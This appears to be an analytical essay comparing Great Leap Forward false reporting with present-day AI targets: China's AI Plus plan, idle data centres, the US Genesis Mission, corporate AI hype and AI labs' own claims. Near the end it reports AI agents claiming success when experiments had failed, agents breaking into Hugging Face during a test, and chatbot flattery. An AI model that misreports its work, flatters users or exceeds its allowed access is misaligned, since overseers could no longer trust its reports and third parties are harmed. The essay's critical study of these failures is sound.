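China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), called in its "AI Plus" plan for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It addressed the plan to every province and ministry and put the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, in charge of coordination. The plan did not define the penetration rate or name anyone to measure it.

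In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, recounts asking several people whether the plan's percentages apply to its six priority fields or to the whole economy. The people he asked, some of them Chinese with a background in law or policy, gave different answers, and most added that the text was unclear. Geopolitechs' *China releases AI Plus policy* interprets the 70 per cent figure as a share of China's people, while *China's AI blueprint* (2025), an editorial in the state magazine Beijing Review, applies it to "AI technology" in general.

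The figures below come from Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) and Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*.

| What an official might count | Figure |
|---|---|
| Users of generative AI, as a share of the population | 42.8% (December 2025) |
| The same users, as a share of internet users | about 54% (December 2025) |
| Larger manufacturers that have adopted AI | more than 30% (reported in August 2026) |

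The first figure rose by 25.2 percentage points in 2025. Two more years at that pace would take it to 93 per cent, well past the target, while the share of manufacturers would still have to more than double to reach it. The target covers smart devices and agents, which none of these figures counts. The State Council's examples of smart devices include AI-powered phones, computers and cars, so people could raise the penetration rate just by replacing their old phones.

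An official could therefore announce success in 2027 without inventing anything, by picking a definition that makes the results look better. A county that missed its grain target in 1958 lacked that option, so it had to lie about the harvest or admit failure.

Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, regards the percentages as aspirations that tell officials and companies where to direct their efforts. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, she asks how anyone will know if the plan has worked, and suggests that output per worker would be a better measure than the number of robots installed. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* also says that Beijing has given no guidance on measurement, but argues that the tight deadline gives institutions a reason to start projects now.

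According to Sheehan, when Beijing announces that a technology is a priority, officials who advance it in almost any way can expect better performance marks and faster promotion. After the 2017 national AI plan, a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund, and a police bureau in Beijing bought software for tracking people on camera.

He considers many of these projects wasteful, but thinks the 2015 and 2017 technology campaigns were worthwhile overall because they drew so much private money and talent into the field. An investor can profit overall even if nine out of ten companies lose money. Officials in 1958 could not treat harvests that way, because one successful village could not feed nine that had failed.

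Sheehan was more doubtful about AI Plus because local governments were short of money and private investors had lost trust in the state. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, agrees, and adds that a hospital may need months or years of development before AI works reliably with its systems. Both were writing in September 2025 and were mostly worried about hospitals, factories and other organisations, so the rapid growth since then in the number of people using AI doesn't refute them.

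### Data centres without customers

The rush to build data centres began before AI Plus. In 2022 Beijing launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a programme to put data centres in the west, where electricity is cheap, to serve the richer east. Reuters (2025) examined government procurement documents and found that state investment in such centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that towns and counties joined in, and that some won investments that large cities wanted.

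Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) reports that local governments judge the success of their AI computing centres by the money invested, the number of server racks and the total computing capacity. The companies expected to rent the machines care about how many hours the chips run and what each answer costs. Officials can therefore meet all their targets even if a centre has no customers.

In July 2025 Xi Jinping, China's leader, complained to officials about the popularity of AI, computing power and electric vehicles. "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" he asked, as quoted in The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*. He also warned against officials who invest recklessly and move on before the debts and failures come to light. Many targets have this weakness, since an official who opens a data centre may be promoted before anyone checks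 how many of its racks are empty.

A month later the State Council issued the AI Plus targets. They concern the use of AI, not the building of data centres, so the two messages are compatible. But an ambitious official could easily pay more attention to the 70 per cent than to Xi's question. Huxiu cites a count of 119 cities whose new five-year plans named AI as an industry to develop. China has 293 prefecture-level cities.

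Several estimates suggest that much of the capacity is idle.

| Source of the estimate | Share of capacity in use |
|---|---|
| Four people who spoke to Reuters, July 2025 | 20–30% |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, for 2025 | 36.8% |
| A research institute of the server maker Inspur, 2026 | about 30% |
| The government's goal | at least 60% |

The academy calculated its figure from 3.8 billion available chip-hours and 1.4 billion used. (A chip-hour is one AI chip available for one hour.) TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* repeats a more dramatic claim that up to 80 per cent of new capacity was idle. That is compatible with the lowest estimate in the table, but it is a poor guide to the average because "up to" gives only a maximum.

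In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) call it lazy to assume, as many people do, that China's data centres are empty. They tracked more than 1,000 facilities totalling over 24 gigawatts of capacity. They sell this data, so they benefit from telling readers that the free estimates are wrong, but counting buildings one by one is a sensible way to check those estimates.

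The disagreement may be partly about definitions. If a centre rents out 600 of its 1,000 chips and customers run those half the time, 60 per cent of its chips are rented but only 30 per cent of its computing power is in use. Occupancy can also differ widely between centres. Huxiu reports that Alibaba's chief executive says almost none of the chips in his company's cloud are idle, but that less than 20 per cent of the racks are occupied at one new hall in western China built for 100,000 Chinese-made chips.

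China is short of the computing power that AI companies most want. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) attributes the idle capacity, mainly at less advanced centres, to incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between buyers and sellers. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, told a conference in November 2026 that surplus and shortage exist at the same time (Yicai Global, *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*).

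This is the closest parallel to the steel campaign. The small furnaces produced millions of tonnes of iron that steelmakers could not use, and some data centres offer computing power that is too slow, too remote or too awkward for the companies that need it. In both cases, an accurate total can still mislead because it includes this output. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the official total for the end of 2025 as 1.59 million petaflops (one petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). This total measures installed capacity, whether or not the machines are in use.

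### Waste that Beijing can see

There is much less evidence that officials falsified their reports. The academy that published the 36.8 per cent figure is affiliated with China's industry ministry, which had good reason to prefer a higher one. In October 1958 the grain ministry also had data that cast doubt on the official account, but the leadership published the false harvest figure anyway.

Beijing also acted on the bad news. Reuters reported that the planning commission had begun a national review of data centres, tightened its scrutiny of new projects and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. The commission wanted developers to show that they had a buyer for the computing power. Governments had cancelled more than 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. The Strategist adds that Beijing told cities not to build large new centres if their existing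 ones ran below half capacity.

These measures have not ended the rush to build. Huxiu counted almost 400 AI computing centres under construction or planned in June 2026, in addition to more than 500 in use. This suggests that accurate information is not enough to prevent waste if officials still benefit from building.

Some reports do exaggerate growth. Huxiu describes a more than tenfold expansion in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, by comparing about 1.2 gigawatts of running data centres in 2025 with a June 2026 figure of 12.5 gigawatts that includes planned ones. If all 12.5 gigawatts were running, Ulanqab would have about half the capacity that Everlyn and colleagues found in all of China. This comparison could be made without lying, and any reader who notices the word "planned" can correct for it.

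Critics inside China can also say in public that the industry exaggerates. The Caixin Global commentary *The Structural Flaws Haunting China's AI Rollout* (2026) describes serious problems beneath impressive figures. The China Media Project describes a speech that called six celebrated AI start-ups risky, overvalued and unprofitable. Attacking start-ups is safer than attacking Xi's policies, so these examples show only that some bad news can circulate.

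### Are Chinese models the new "satellites"?

The Daily Economy's *China’s AI Hype Echoes Mao’s ‘Satellite’ Era* takes the comparison much further, arguing that China's lead in AI is as exaggerated as the grain sputniks were. The writer's grandfather led a production team in rural northern China during the Leap. The article argues that China develops AI mainly because America does, that censorship deprives Chinese chatbots of information, and that a state which fears disruption cannot lead in a field that depends on it.

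The commentary dates from early 2025 and contains almost no evidence about how well the models work. Its best point is the author's guess that most of the 4,311 companies listed in official documents as leading AI enterprises were not really developing AI. The guess is plausible because the label could attract subsidies.

The models themselves are a poor example of false reporting because outsiders can test them. DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies let anyone download their models, so an exaggerated claim would not last long. In April 2025, a DeepSeek model beat Meta's Maverick on Artificial Analysis's index. In September 2026, Everlyn and colleagues placed China at the frontier of the global race and singled out GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which are also downloadable.

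These results don't refute what the commentary says about censorship. A model can be excellent at programming and still refuse to discuss Chinese politics.

### The Genesis Mission

The American government has also set dates for AI. On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission. The order required the Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories, to combine federal supercomputers and scientific data in a platform for AI-assisted research.

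| Deadline | What the department had to do |
|---|---|
| 60 days (23 January 2026) | List at least 20 scientific and technological challenges |
| 90 days (22 February) | Identify the available computing resources |
| 120 days (24 March) | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more |
| 240 days (22 July) | Review laboratories where robots could run experiments under AI direction |
| 270 days (21 August) | Try to demonstrate a first working version on at least one challenge |

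The first four tasks produce lists, plans and reviews, which a department can deliver on time whether or not AI helps anyone make a discovery. In February the department announced 26 challenges, six more than the minimum, which shows that the administrators were doing their work but gives little evidence of scientific progress.

Only the last deadline is for demonstrating something that works, and the department is required only to try. The department picks the challenge, runs the demonstration and reports on its own progress each year. A reported success would therefore be unverified until outside scientists had used the platform on their own problems.

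The department's larger goal, to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, is as hard to measure as China's 70 per cent target. If officials counted scientific papers, AI could quickly double the number without improving the research. Individual results are easier to judge. If the platform designs a new material, another laboratory can make and test it.

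### Backyard furnaces in the office

The best-known comparison between the Leap and AI targets is Han Lee's essay "The AI Great Leap Forward", which is about ordinary companies. Lee published it on his blog on 5 April 2026, and the newsletter Fred Talks (2026) reprinted it two days later. He argues that executives who order every employee to build something with AI are repeating Mao's steel campaign.

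He first argues that marketing staff, salespeople and product managers build AI tools without knowing how to test them, and he compares these tools to the backyard furnaces of the Great Leap Forward. He says the tools look professional but give wrong answers, and nobody notices because nobody on the team knows what a right answer would look like.

Teams then report ever larger gains from AI, much as officials reported ever larger grain harvests during the Great Leap Forward. One team might claim that AI cut its development time by 40 per cent, another that it cut theirs by 60 per cent, and a third that it has automated 80 per cent of its analysts' work. Nobody asks how the teams measured this, and the board is pleased with the figures and invests more. The company then ranks employees on a leaderboard by how many prompts they write or how much of their code AI produces, and staff start working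 to raise their rank.

Lee also compares middle managers and software testers to the sparrows that Mao had people kill in 1958 for eating grain. The sparrows had also eaten insects, which then multiplied. Lee argues that companies that dismiss these employees discover months later what problems the employees had been preventing. He adds that employees who have to write down their expertise for AI agents will leave out the most important parts to keep their jobs.

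In *The AI Great Leap Forward (a warning)*, Amundsen (2026) called the comparison a sobering way to look at the present.

Lee's account of the incentives is convincing. A manager who cannot judge a tool's quality will tend to reward what he can count, and his staff will give him more of it. This is another case of Prendergast's yes-man problem, which can occur even when staff do not fear arrest.

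But Lee offers very little data. The 40, 60 and 80 per cent claims come from unnamed teams, and he does not say which company has the leaderboard. He links to a Business Insider article about an "AI week" at Meta and to a public software project called "anti-distill". The project suggests that somebody has thought about withholding expertise from AI, but it does not show how many employees do it.

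Lee's one detailed business example is Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In 2024 it announced that it would replace Salesforce, a large business software supplier, and other suppliers with tools it had built using AI. According to Lee, it instead replaced Salesforce with another supplier's product. The plan failed, or was at least abandoned, but the announcement was not a false report because it only described what Klarna intended to do.

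The furnace analogy is also weak because peasants with mud furnaces had no help from anyone who knew how to make iron, while an employee with a coding agent has a tool that can already do much of a programmer's work. Lee's warning about testing still stands, since the agent may build the wrong thing and an untrained employee may not notice. But that employee has a much better chance of making something useful than a peasant did in 1958.

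Lee also makes his prediction hard to test by writing that companies are still in the "reporting phase", when the numbers look good and the famine has yet to come. Both good and bad results would then fit his prediction.

### What companies can measure

Companies can exaggerate the benefits of AI without anyone reporting a false number. Suppose a programmer spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and AI halves that time. Her team can truthfully report that AI has cut coding time by 50 per cent, but she has saved only five hours, or 12.5 per cent of her week. An executive who takes the report to mean that the team will produce twice as much will be disappointed. In one of Lee's examples, a team claims to have automated most of its work but still employs as many people. That team could be exaggerating too, or it could be doing more work than before.

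Leaderboards that rank employees by the number of prompts they send have a similar flaw. An employee who solves a problem with one good prompt will rank below a colleague who needs thirty, and anyone can easily climb the table by asking the AI pointless questions. The count is still accurate, and becomes an overstatement only when a manager presents it as a measure of productivity. A company might do the same with the volume of code that AI writes.

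Profits are harder to inflate this way. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 37 per cent of companies reported at least some effect of AI on their operating profit, and that this share had not grown. Most companies had apparently spent money on AI without seeing a result in their accounts.

That is evidence of disappointing returns, and perhaps of waste, but only weak evidence of false reporting. If inflated claims had convinced everyone at the top, more companies would presumably have told McKinsey that AI had raised their profits. Company accounts may give leaders a figure that does not depend on their subordinates' enthusiasm, as the state's grain warehouses could have done in 1958.

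The survey can't show how much of the spending was wasted. A company may need a year or two to reorganise its work around a new tool, and its profits may fall in the meantime. Competition can also hide a real benefit. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs and then its prices, customers gain and profits stay the same.

A company could find out more by giving AI tools to a randomly chosen half of its teams and comparing their finished work with that of the teams still waiting for the tools. Someone outside both groups would have to judge the work without knowing which teams had used AI.

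## Which conditions turn pressure into false reports

The people in charge wanted fast progress in every case so far, but only some of them received false reports. Five conditions help explain the difference:

1. The reporter's career depends on the number.
2. The reporter also makes the measurement.
3. Nobody independent checks it.
4. Superiors punish dissent.
5. Leaders take large decisions before reality can contradict the number.

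| Case | Career at stake | Reporter measures | No independent check | Dissent punished | Big decisions come first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain, 1958 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Harvest nearly doubled on paper |
| Steel, 1958 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Unusable iron counted |
| China's atomic bomb | Yes | Yes | Until the explosion | Less than elsewhere | No | Accurate |
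| Warp Speed vaccine trial | Yes | Partly (blinded) | No | No | Partly (doses bought early) | Accurate |
| Llama 4's leaderboard score | Probably | No, but Meta chose the version | No | Unclear | No | Overstated, exposed in two days |
| OpenAI's release tests | Probably | Yes | Mostly | Some staff feared it | Often | Haste, no proven false results |
| Anthropic's research speed-up | Partly | Yes | Partly (METR) | No sign of it | Possibly | Reassuring wording, later revised |
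| AI mathematics | Yes | No | No | No | No | One false claim, then accurate |
| China's AI targets | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Waste, little proven falsehood |

Several entries are judgement calls, especially those about careers inside AI companies. Only the grain reports clearly meet all five conditions. The bomb's engineers had their careers at stake and did their own measuring, yet they reported accurately, so those two conditions are not enough to produce false reports. Meta overstated its score even though outsiders could check it, and they quickly exposed the claim.

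Washington also bought vaccine doses early, but it knew it was gambling, whereas Beijing thought the grain existed.

Five conditions can combine in 32 ways, so nine cases cannot show how much each one matters. Other research helps, starting with a mathematical model of a ruler whose advisers fear him.

### The dictator's dilemma

A ruler whom everyone fears cannot easily find out what is going on. Putkaradze (2024), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, turned this old idea into two equations:

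dv = α(−v + e) dt + σ dW

de = −k g(e, v) dt

Here v is the gap between real output and the plan, and is negative when output falls short. The advisers' distortion is e, so the ruler sees a gap of v − e. He corrects the gap he sees at a rate α, while random shocks such as bad weather, σ dW, continually disturb output. The function g is never negative, so the advisers' distortion can only grow, and it grows faster when the country is further from the plan.

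Suppose steel output is 10 million tonnes short and the advisers admit to only 2 million. With α at 0.5 a month, the value Putkaradze uses, the ruler orders corrections of 1 million tonnes a month when he needs 5 million. Once the real shortfall equals the part his advisers are hiding, he sees no gap and stops ordering corrections.

In the simulations, the advisers start out honest and the ruler does well at first, shrinking the gap about tenfold in roughly a year. The gap then grows, and after twelve and a half years it is several times its original size, although the ruler still thinks things are going fairly well. Listening to ten advisers instead of one does not prevent this, because all ten bias their reports in the same direction, so a ruler needs an adviser with different incentives.

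Much of this result follows from Putkaradze's assumption that advisers never become more honest. He argues that an adviser who suddenly told the truth would have to explain why things had apparently got worse. That is plausible, though he accepts that a competent adviser could correct a small lie by hiding the change among ordinary ups and downs. He also had to guess how fast distortion grows, and chose a hundredfold in eight years because democracies usually change their leaders after eight to ten years.

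He then compared the model with the gap between official figures and Western estimates for Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940. The curve fits reasonably well, but he had chosen two of its parameters to match those same data and set the size of the random shocks from the data's spread. He did not test the model's predictions on any other data.

The fitted curve also starts with a distortion of almost 10 million tonnes in 1924, when Stalin took power, although in the theory a new ruler's advisers begin by telling the truth. The model can describe the growing gap in the Soviet data, but the data are therefore weak evidence that fear caused it.

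### Soviet managers who added to their output

Soviet factory managers constantly faced the first two conditions. Each factory had a monthly quota, and if output fell short by even one percentage point, the director lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of his basic salary. Russians called the imaginary goods in managers' reports *pripiski*, or "add-ons".

*Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) examined records of 59 Soviet trials from 1946–47 and 88 proven cases that Communist Party investigators handled between 1943 and 1962. Where the records give a figure, the fraud averaged 25 per cent of the plan in the trials and 22 per cent in the Party's cases. For example, a factory that makes 75 tonnes and reports meeting a plan of 100 overstates its output by a third. By comparison, China's provinces overstated their 1958 harvest by about 125 per cent.

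These were only the frauds that somebody caught. Former Soviet officials and managers described small frauds as common and large ones as rare, and Harrison agrees that the files show only a small part of the fraud. He argues indirectly, from surveys in which 2 per cent of scientists admitted fabricating data and 34 per cent admitted lesser offences, and infers that Soviet managers must also have committed many more small frauds than large ones. That seems likely, but nobody can count the frauds that went undetected.

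Customers did a lot to limit how much producers exaggerated their output. *Pripiski (plan fraud)* (Harrison, 2016) gives the example of a steelworks that reports 100 tonnes and delivers 70. The buyer is 30 tonnes short and may miss his own target, so he has a reason to complain unless the steelworks can win him over.

In August 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported that it had met its monthly plan, though it did not finish the work until 15 September. It did the same in September, this time with encouragement from the regional Party. The false reporting was probably exposed because the factory won third prize in a national competition and its workers complained that it had not earned the prize.

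Managers also had a selfish reason to limit their claims, since a factory that beat its plan could expect a higher target next time. In 16 cases where the records give the claim, the median claim was 100.9 per cent of the plan. In the Chinese countryside in 1958, by contrast, the rewards went to whoever claimed the most.

Fear of punishment seems to have done less to limit fraud. During a brief crackdown in 1946–47, the courts imposed long sentences and four death sentences. At other times, the Party settled four in five cases it investigated with a reassignment or something milder, and the penalties were not clearly related to the size of the fraud. The managers were valuable, and their superiors often shared the credit for the false figures.

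The restraints failed when a whole region joined in. In 1958 Khrushchev launched a campaign to match American meat consumption per person by 1965. The Party leader of Riazan province, Aleksei Larionov, made extravagant promises, Khrushchev endorsed them, and other regions followed. Officials slaughtered breeding stock and counted the same deliveries several times as they passed between provinces. The meat never reached the shops. Larionov shot himself, and the scandal broke in January 1961.

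Harrison found that Soviet fraud came in waves, in which cases became larger as well as more frequent. He suspects that managers copied one another, which would explain why fraud could surge without any obvious change in economic conditions. Claims of record harvests spread between Chinese counties in a similar way.

### Lights seen from space

Researchers can check official economic figures against satellite measurements of light at night, which tends to increase as an economy grows and is hard to fake. Martinez (2022) did this across countries in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* and estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so true growth of 4 per cent would be reported as 5.4 per cent.

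In an interview with the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy (2022), he said that autocratic governments mostly leave their trade figures alone, because other countries record the same trade. They inflate public investment and government spending, which no outsider can verify. This is some of the best evidence that independent checks matter, because the same government reports more truthfully when others can test its figures.

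Chinese city leaders also exaggerate their performance more when their careers are at stake. *Career Incentives, Tournament Competition, and Performance Manipulation* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that exaggeration grows during a leader's first term and peaks in its last year. Leaders exaggerate more when their rivals do well, particularly rivals from cities with similar economies. The paper's evidence suggests that exaggerating improves a leader's chances of promotion.

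Pressure can also distort an economy without false reporting. Chinese provinces typically set growth targets above the national one, and cities often set theirs higher still, according to *How China's GDP Targets Shape Its Economy*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. Chang, Wang and Xiong (2025) found in *Taming Cycles* that regions falling short of their targets borrowed more, sold more land and built more infrastructure. They estimate that excessive targets added debt worth 14 per cent of GDP between 2011 and 2019. The construction was real, so it counted as growth, but growth became a worse guide to how companies and households were doing.

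### When Chinese cities had to use social media

From 2011, China's central government required city governments to publish information, including economic figures, on social media such as WeChat. Cities joined at different times. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences in timing to study whether publicity makes officials more honest.

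A study of 292 cities from 2011 to 2019 measured exaggeration by comparing reported GDP with light at night. Local governments still calculated their own GDP in those years, and they overstated growth by 2.3 percentage points on average. Adopting WeChat reduced the overstatement by about 0.49 points.

The average combines opposite effects in different cities. Wang and colleagues measured civic engagement by how often people sued the local government or wrote on its official message boards, relative to population. In their main estimates, WeChat reduced the exaggeration by about 1.3 points in a city one standard deviation above average for engagement and increased it by about 0.35 points in a city one standard deviation below. Officials in less engaged cities had gained a new way to advertise inflated figures to people unlikely to challenge them.

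Citizens could notice that a supposedly booming district was full of closed shops, even if few could calculate their city's GDP. In Liaoning, a province whose governor later admitted that data had been falsified, complaints about government figures rose sharply after the first city joined WeChat. Posts with specific economic data were associated with less exaggeration, and promotional posts without data were associated with more.

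More honest governments might simply have been more likely to use WeChat. To test this, Wang and colleagues looked at sulphur dioxide emissions, which cities also misreport but did not have to publish on social media. They found no clear link between WeChat use and the accuracy of the emissions figures.

The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. If WeChat had no average effect, chance would produce a difference as large as 0.49 points about 6 per cent of the time. A second statistical method gave a reduction of 3 points, which is more than the average exaggeration. The evidence for a difference between engaged and unengaged cities is stronger in the main analysis, but it is also uncertain under the second method.

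### Who would catch an AI lab?

The economist Amartya Sen argues that democracies can easily avoid famines because information moves freely in them. *What do leaders know?* (Livan and Marsili, 2018) quotes a passage in which Sen cites Mao's words to the 7,000 officials in 1962: "Without democracy, you have no understanding of what is happening down below". An AI lab is not a democracy either, but it has competitors and operates in a society with a free press and courts.

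The most obvious difference is that rival labs gain by publicising each other's mistakes, as they did with OpenAI's Erdős claim, while Chinese counties did not. But labs also have a common interest in making AI look impressive. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that there are economic and political reasons to keep overselling benchmark results, beyond any wish to know what the models can do. A lab will readily say that a competitor's score is inflated, but it has less reason to say that the test itself means little, because its own scores would lose value too.

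Customers can find a product's faults by using it, and ChatGPT's users exposed its flattery within three days. But the person who buys an AI system for a company may need the purchase to look like a success. Cory Doctorow, a critic of AI, repeats a consultant's account of an anonymous head of AI at a billion-dollar firm, who called his own job "totally fraudulent" but said it was the only route to promotion left there. He is in much the same position as a Soviet buyer who signs for goods that have not arrived, though he is only one example.

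Journalists revealed the one-week test of GPT-4o and Meta's delays, while China's newspapers in 1958 printed the claims of record harvests. But reporters depend on leaks, and the GPT-4o story came too late to affect the launch.

Investors have money at risk and can sue a company that deceives them, but they also reward good news, and executives paid in shares benefit when they do. In a 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey of more than 3,000 firms, cited by Harrison, accounting fraud had affected 6.6 per cent of firms that gave senior executives no performance-related pay and 15.5 per cent of those where it made up more than half of their pay. The firms may have differed in other ways, but the survey shows that false accounts also occur outside planned economies.

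The freedom to resign may be the largest difference between AI labs and China during the Great Leap Forward. David Robinson left OpenAI and criticised it in a national magazine, whereas Peng Dehuai lost his post and had to confess. But the most worried employees lose their access when they leave, and their replacements may be easier to please. This would matter less if companies protected people who objected and stayed.

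### What outsiders cannot see

These corrections work badly on a model that a company keeps to itself, such as Meta's Behemoth or OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. A lab may use the model for months to build its successor, and a model can cause harm before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. These risks remain even if an unreleased model cannot mislead customers and the company has to show its product eventually.

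Redaction causes a similar problem, as in METR's report on Anthropic. The best defence is that METR itself had read the deleted evidence.

Labs also design many of their own safety tests. They know their models best, and an outsider starting from nothing might miss important dangers. But a company is unlikely to find a fault it has not thought to test for, as OpenAI learned with flattery. Publishing the results helps only if some readers have the knowledge and time to challenge them, much as WeChat helped only where citizens were engaged.

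AI agents are another case in which the reporter also does the measuring. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four attempts to have AI carry out research on its own. The models repeatedly reported success when experiments had clearly failed, partly because they relied on summary files written during the experiments instead of checking the raw logs. At one stage, an agent called its paper the "first ever" in a field regardless of what it had found. A person with enough expertise can still check the logs, whereas by 1959 people had eaten much of the grain and it could no longer be measured.

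Finally, a few people control each company. Livan and Marsili model a society where everyone begins with a weak hint about the truth and repeatedly listens to their contacts. They add a small group of leaders who start with no information but are all connected to one another. The leaders keep hearing their own opinions back and mistake them for new evidence.

Suppose 10,000 people each have a 51 per cent chance of starting with the right answer. Livan and Marsili's formulas give them about a 98 per cent chance of settling on it together if nobody has special influence. That chance falls to about 66 per cent if 1 per cent of them form a leading group and everyone else has four contacts. Nobody in the model lies or fears anyone, so a lab with a tight circle at the top could go wrong even if its staff were honest. But a chief executive with firm control can stop a project in a day once someone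 convinces him that it is failing, and his competitors don't have to follow him if he is wrong.

### A market or the provinces' contest?

Competition can reward either honesty or exaggeration, depending on whether the judge can check the results directly. A customer choosing between two coding models can try both on her own code. Mao could not inspect the provinces' harvests himself, so he compared their reports, and a province that exaggerated more looked better.

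AI labs compete in both ways. Competition over released models works mostly like a market, and competition over mathematical proofs that a public checker can verify does so even more clearly. Competition over unreleased models, safety and the speed of internal research is more like the contest between the provinces, because investors and governments have to judge these largely from what the companies report.

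The study of city leaders by Xu and colleagues suggests a way to tell which kind of competition is stronger. If labs behave like Chinese city leaders, they should exaggerate most just after a close rival has done well. Meta's inflated score fits this pattern, since it came within months of DeepSeek's success. But OpenAI hurried out GPT-5.2 after Google released Gemini 3, and the model still did well in outside tests. A researcher could check this properly by comparing the advertised scores from every major launch of the past few years with those that outsiders later measured.
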